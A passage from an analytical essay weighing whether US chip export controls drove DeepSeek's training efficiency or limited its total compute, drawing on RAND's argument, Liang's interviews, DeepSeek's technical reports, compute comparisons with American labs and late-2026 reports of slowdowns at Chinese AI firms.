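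However, these figures are counts of contributions, not shares of each country's research. China's overall output of AI papers grew relative to America's, so its count would probably have risen for almost any topic. ChatGPT's release, less than two months after the first rule, also led researchers everywhere to look for cheaper ways to run language models. The search terms include "microcontroller" and "mobile devices", which have little to do with training on data-centre chips. Jin and colleagues describe an association rather than a cause. That association, together with Liang's remarks and Meta's slower move to 8-bit training, makes some overall effect believable, but High-Flyer's thrift in 2021 and V3's place near the trend suggest that it was not large.

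The third version of the claim requires far more than that. If the controls left DeepSeek with half the chips it would otherwise have had, it would have had to become twice as efficient as it would have been without them to make up for the loss. V3's eleven-fold saving over Llama 3.1 405B can't simply be counted toward that doubling, because most of it came from a type of model that DeepSeek could have built, and probably would have built, on unrestricted chips. Nobody has shown that the shortage itself doubled DeepSeek's efficiency, or came close to doing so.

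Even a large gain in efficiency would not necessarily improve China's position relative to the United States, because DeepSeek publishes its methods. If a published method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, a laboratory with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. Amodei expected American companies to use any of DeepSeek's ideas that were new to them in training runs costing billions of dollars. DeepSeek's GRPO did spread this way. According to Moolenaar's letter, Nvidia used R1 to write some of the low-level code for its chips.

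Copying takes time, and some methods may suit one company's systems better than another's, so DeepSeek could have a few months' advantage from an invention before its rivals use it. Publishing also brings influence. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers use Chinese open models about as readily as Chinese researchers do, and they suggest that the controls made openness more attractive to Chinese companies. That influence could benefit China, but it is separate from any gain in training efficiency.

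The rest of the third version is mostly a prediction about Chinese chips. In November 2026, experts told the news agency AFP that tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term and giving Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But companies that spend more to replace a product can still be worse off than if they had been able to buy it.

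China's effort to develop its own chips also began before the controls. The Cipher Brief dates the government's main investment from 2014, and Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018. The controls may have accelerated this work, and if Chinese chips eventually match Nvidia's, the benefit to China of that acceleration could outweigh the harm from years of shortage. But the harm comes first. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed the chip restrictions for the delay.

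## Judging the claim that the controls still limited total compute

Even if the controls did little to make DeepSeek efficient, they may have limited what it could do with that efficiency. V3's training run probably used only 2% to 5% of the chip time that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had in a year. The company also needed chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, and the run is almost no evidence of whether it had enough.

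The claim has two parts. The first is that DeepSeek had less computing power than it could have used, which nearly every AI company would say of itself. The second is that the export controls were a main reason for the shortage, which is much harder to establish.

### RAND's argument of February 2025

The research institute RAND published a widely cited version of the argument two weeks after R1 came out. Its authors, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reasoned roughly as follows:

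1. Efficiency gains are normal in AI. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
2. A company can use such a gain to match an existing model with fewer chips, or to build a better model with the chips it has. DeepSeek did the former. American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use the same methods to do the latter.
3. Chips matter outside the final training run too. Lin and Heim compare AI research to chemistry, where people throw away many mixtures before they find one that works. Reasoning models also give better answers when they have more computing power to think with.
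4. A company with more chips can therefore run more experiments, serve more users and generate more training data, and these advantages add up over time.

They also argue that if scarcity led to better research, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. This argument is weaker, because the leading companies also have more staff, data and customers.

The rest of the argument is sound and doesn't depend on knowing how many chips DeepSeek had. But it only shows that a shortage would have mattered. Lin and Heim rely on a remark by Liang as evidence that DeepSeek really was short of chips.

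### The same method with ten times the chips

Suppose DeepSeek had owned 20,480 H800s instead of 2,048, and each had run as fast as in the real run. In the same 54 days, the cluster would have performed 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek could have used the extra capacity in several ways:

| Use of the larger cluster | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the same model sooner | V3 in 5.4 days |
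| Try more designs | Ten V3-sized runs in 54 days |
| Train one larger model | 117 billion active parameters and 47 trillion tokens, each 3.2 times V3's figure |

This estimate is slightly optimistic, because chips in larger clusters usually spend more time waiting, and DeepSeek's network design supported at most 16,384 chips. Even so, the larger model would have taken a little less computation than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

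A rival with ten times the chips and half the efficiency would still get five times as much useful computation as DeepSeek.

People often go further and say that efficiency makes each extra chip more valuable. Whether it does depends on how the chips are used. If a company has C chips that each do e units of useful work, its output when serving users is roughly e × C, so doubling e doubles what one more chip adds. The same is true of the number of experiments it can run.

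The quality of a single model grows much more slowly, and a common rule of thumb is that it follows the logarithm of e × C, where e is efficiency and C is compute. Since log(e × C) = log e + log C, doubling e gives every company the same improvement, however many chips it has. An extra chip still adds as much quality as before, and a company with ten times the chips keeps the same lead. Greater efficiency therefore makes chips more valuable for serving and experiments and, by this rule, no less valuable for training.

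### Liang's statements in 2024

In July 2024 Liang told the magazine 暗涌Waves that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, and that its problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. This remark is more credible than similar ones he made later, because he was not seeking investors, by his own account, and five months before V3 he did not yet have a famous success to explain.

RAND presents Liang's statement as an admission that the embargo was the company's "primary constraint", but he compared chips only with money, not with talent, data or anything else.

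In the same interview, he estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one factor of two to model design and training methods and another to data. If he was right, DeepSeek needed more chips than its rivals at the time, even though it could legally buy fewer.

### Limits on DeepSeek's service in early 2025

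After R1's release, DeepSeek had more users than it could serve. On February 6, 2025, it stopped selling credit for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, citing a shortage of server capacity. Sales resumed almost three weeks later. DeepSeek then cut its API prices by up to 75% for use between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, which makes sense if its chips were fully used during the day and partly idle at night.

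(DeepSeek had also restricted new accounts in late January, but it blamed that on malicious attacks, so it is poor evidence of a chip shortage.)

These limits show that capacity was tight, but the controls may not have been the cause. A sudden rush of users can overload any company. Sam Altman said in the same month that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages. Until April, DeepSeek could also legally buy H20s, which are good for serving users, so it may not have had time to install more.

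### The reported delay on Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful training run. According to the report, Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend, and Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for running the model, and missed its planned May launch.

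Outsiders can confirm that no model called R2 appeared and that DeepSeek's next major model was V4, in April 2026. DeepSeek had never announced a date for R2, so the claims about the delay and its cause both depend on the newspaper's sources. Another cause given in the same report was slow labelling of training data.

The story is technically plausible. A few months earlier, Gregory Allen of CSIS had told Congress that moving all of DeepSeek's work from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's equivalent would probably take several years. Raw speed was less of an obstacle. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, about 3,400 of them would in theory match V3's cluster.

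If the report is accurate, Huawei's Ascend chips could not yet replace Nvidia's for training. It is less clear that the controls caused the delay, because DeepSeek was apparently trying the Ascend chips partly at the Chinese government's request.

### What DeepSeek wrote about V3.2, V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), says in its conclusion that the model knows less about the world than the best closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek planned to close the gap by using more computation for pre-training.

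McGuire cites this paper as one of several places where DeepSeek named access to computing power as its "single biggest constraint". The paper's conclusion makes a more modest claim. In it, the engineers write that they used less computation than their rivals, but they don't explain why, and they list two other weaknesses. V3.2 also descends from V3's base model, so much of the difference reflects a decision made in 2024. The passage is good evidence that DeepSeek used less computation than its rivals and that this held its model back, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek couldn't get the chips.

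When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it made its most direct admission so far that its compute was limited. It told customers that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited the service's availability, Baptista reported for Reuters. The company expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were available in quantity later in the year.

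The two models' sizes make this explanation believable. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro has 49 billion active parameters and Flash has 13 billion, so Pro needs about 3.8 times as much computation per token. Pro also has 5.6 times as many total parameters, which affects how much memory it needs. Both ratios are well below 12. DeepSeek may have priced Pro partly to keep demand down, though companies also charge more for their best product when they have plenty of capacity.

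The notice was about serving users and did not mention training. DeepSeek did not blame the export controls in the parts Baptista quotes. But the notice fits Liang's later account to investors, which implies that DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 Nvidia chips when V4 came out.

DeepSeek has been vaguer about V4's training hardware, and some of the coverage is misleading. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips. In Baptista's more specific account, the claim came from Huawei and covered only part of V4-Flash's training, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no mention of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model descriptions or technical reports. The V4 report describes testing a communication technique on both Nvidia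 and Huawei chips, but the speed-ups it gives are for running models and for the answer-writing stage of reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence that Huawei's chips handled pre-training.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) calls computing, storage and bandwidth demands "the primary bottleneck to further lowering deployment costs". This refers to the expense of processing long conversations, a problem for any company that runs such models, though it is easy to misquote as a reference to a chip shortage in China. The paper's remark that a gap with "giant models" remains on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge is more relevant to whether the controls limited total compute.

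### DeepSeek compared with American laboratories

No company publishes a complete list of its chips, so any comparison is approximate. The table combines estimates of total stock with the computation used for individual models.

| | DeepSeek | American example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in early 2025, in H100 equivalents | 6,000 to 18,000 | 200,000, the low end of "hundreds of thousands" | 11 to 33 |
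| Most recent figure for stock | about 20,000 in July 2026 | about 275,000 in one xAI data centre in December 2025 | 14 |
| Training run in 2024 | V3, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Later training run | V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 50 |

RAND gives no source for the "hundreds of thousands" it attributes to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. McGuire's xAI figure covers a single site, so the second ratio is too low as a comparison between companies. In the other direction, Liang may have left out rented chips, including the Blackwells that probably trained V4.

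The FLOP figure for V4-Pro is the rule of six applied to the 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4*. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, which the V4-Pro figure leaves out, so the ratio of 50 is somewhat too high. But even a ratio of 25 would be a large gap, especially as Grok 4 came out nine months before V4. V4-Pro also took only a quarter of the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B nearly two years earlier.

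DeepSeek's growth is better evidence than the ratio at any one time. The compute used in its largest published pre-training run grew about threefold in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, or 3.7-fold counting the V4-Flash run as well. McGuire puts the growth in compute for leading training runs at 4.2-fold a year, or nearly sevenfold over the same period. DeepSeek scaled up, as its engineers had said they wanted to, but by less than the leaders did.

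This could still be partly a choice. V4.1-Flash activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek presents it as a low-cost assistant for a large number of users. A company with plenty of chips might also have built such a model, but it would probably have built a much larger one as well.

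### Signs of a slowdown in November 2026

The newest evidence concerns Chinese laboratories in general. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, describes Chinese companies hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad days before Washington restricted foreign data centres that serve them. A major cloud provider and several smaller laboratories were considering deals, and traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips. Companies that already had enough computing power would have had little reason to hurry to rent more.

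By the end of the month, Tencent had delayed a model and other companies had also changed their plans. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai had postponed its next release because of the restrictions and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. Alibaba also said it would train its next model on Chinese chips.

These reports are only a few weeks old, and a company that is late for other reasons may blame the chip rules. For DeepSeek itself, there is only a forecast. Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, listed it among the laboratories that the crackdown could slow. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought DeepSeek might cope better than Z.ai or Moonshot because it had focused on efficient design and already used Huawei chips for some of its work.

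Investors seem to have expected tighter rules to hurt model developers and help domestic chipmakers. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November amid a scandal over alleged ties to Chinese intelligence, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell on fears of tighter rules, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). The chipmaker Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%.

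### Other reasons DeepSeek might have been short of chips

DeepSeek may have had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google partly because it had less money, as any start-up would. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes this mainly to the controls. The gap could also reflect lower revenue at the Chinese companies.

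A company is short of chips, rather than unable to afford the ones on sale, if it has money it can't spend on them or has to pay above the normal price. By Liang's description, DeepSeek was short of chips in 2024. By 2026 it was raising outside money, so money had apparently become a limit too. Tencent and Alibaba are better evidence of a chip shortage than DeepSeek, because both are rich and still seem to lack chips.

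DeepSeek's research may have been limited by its small staff, since a team can only design and analyse so many experiments. The team is small by the standards of its American rivals, although it isn't tiny, as the V4 report mentions a survey of 85 of the company's developers and researchers. If people were the main limit, chips would sit idle. But DeepSeek moved servers to research at night, when its users needed fewer of them. A small staff also can't explain why the company stopped selling API credit, or why V4-Pro was expensive to serve.

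A worldwide shortage also keeps American companies from buying as many chips as they want. Allen told Congress that Nvidia would have grown faster if its manufacturer, TSMC, had had more capacity. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had to compete with Microsoft and Meta for the same limited supply, and might have lost.

The best way to separate the two causes would be to compare chip prices in China with prices elsewhere. A worldwide shortage makes a chip expensive everywhere, while export controls make it more expensive in China than elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that prices for restricted chips in China have risen, but gives no foreign prices for comparison. The timing of the November delays points to the controls, since no one has reported that the worldwide shortage suddenly got worse that month.

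**Beijing's own policy** has become a stronger explanation with time. In December 2025 Washington announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire rates at over six times the H20's processing power. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own industry could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. But American conditions have complicated approvals, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

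If Washington approves a chip sale and Beijing blocks it, Beijing is responsible for the missing chips. McGuire thinks Beijing's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, which would make it a response to the controls. But Beijing could equally want to guarantee customers for Huawei. A count of approved but undelivered H200s would show how much of the shortage China has imposed on itself, but no such count seems to be public.

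Beijing's policy can't fully explain DeepSeek's limited compute. Liang complained about the embargo in 2024, a year before officials reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei's Ascend chips. US export controls also still ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips to China, regardless of Beijing's policy.

The controls were probably a main cause of DeepSeek's shortage in 2024, when Liang had money to spend and Washington had banned the chips he wanted. The evidence for early 2025 is mixed. In 2026 the controls, the worldwide shortage, the cost of expansion and Beijing's policy all played some part, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

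### If DeepSeek could get Blackwells anyway

The biggest problem for the claim is that DeepSeek very likely trained V4 on Blackwell chips, which the controls are meant to keep from it. If so, that raises the question of what the controls still limit.

Defenders of the controls reply that a smaller and more expensive supply is still a limit. The estimates for V4 support the claim that the supply is smaller. Will DePue's best guess for V4-Pro was 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, while a single American data centre has the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H200s.

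National figures show a similar pattern. A researcher cited by EconoTimes put about 70% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 10% in China. Roughly a third of China's share came from Chinese-made chips, a third from chips licensed or imported before the controls, and a third from chips that got round the rules. On these figures, the United States has seven times China's computing power, and would have about ten and a half times as much if China lacked the chips that got round the rules. Evasion has therefore weakened the controls considerably, raising China's domestic computing power by half, but most of the gap remains. The researcher stressed that the estimate for smuggling was especially uncertain, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

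The point about cost is weaker. *The Information* reported that people took servers apart abroad and brought thousands of chips into China for DeepSeek, which must have been expensive if true. But DeepSeek may instead have rented its Blackwells abroad, possibly at the same price as any other customer, in which case the controls would not have made V4 more expensive to train. Nobody has published what DeepSeek paid.

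Chinese-made chips could also loosen the limit. McGuire expected Huawei to produce no more than 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions, and did not expect a Huawei chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since said that its next-generation chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to China Money Network. But an earlier launch does not mean that Huawei will make the chip in large numbers, and an analyst quoted in the same article says that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

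Defenders of the controls can't keep replying that the controls reduced the supply of chips, because that would be true at almost any level of leakage. They should name a result that would prove them wrong. A reasonable one would be a DeepSeek training run about as large as the biggest American runs of the same year, on any chips the company could get. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips. If it again publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone will be able to calculate the size of the run quickly.
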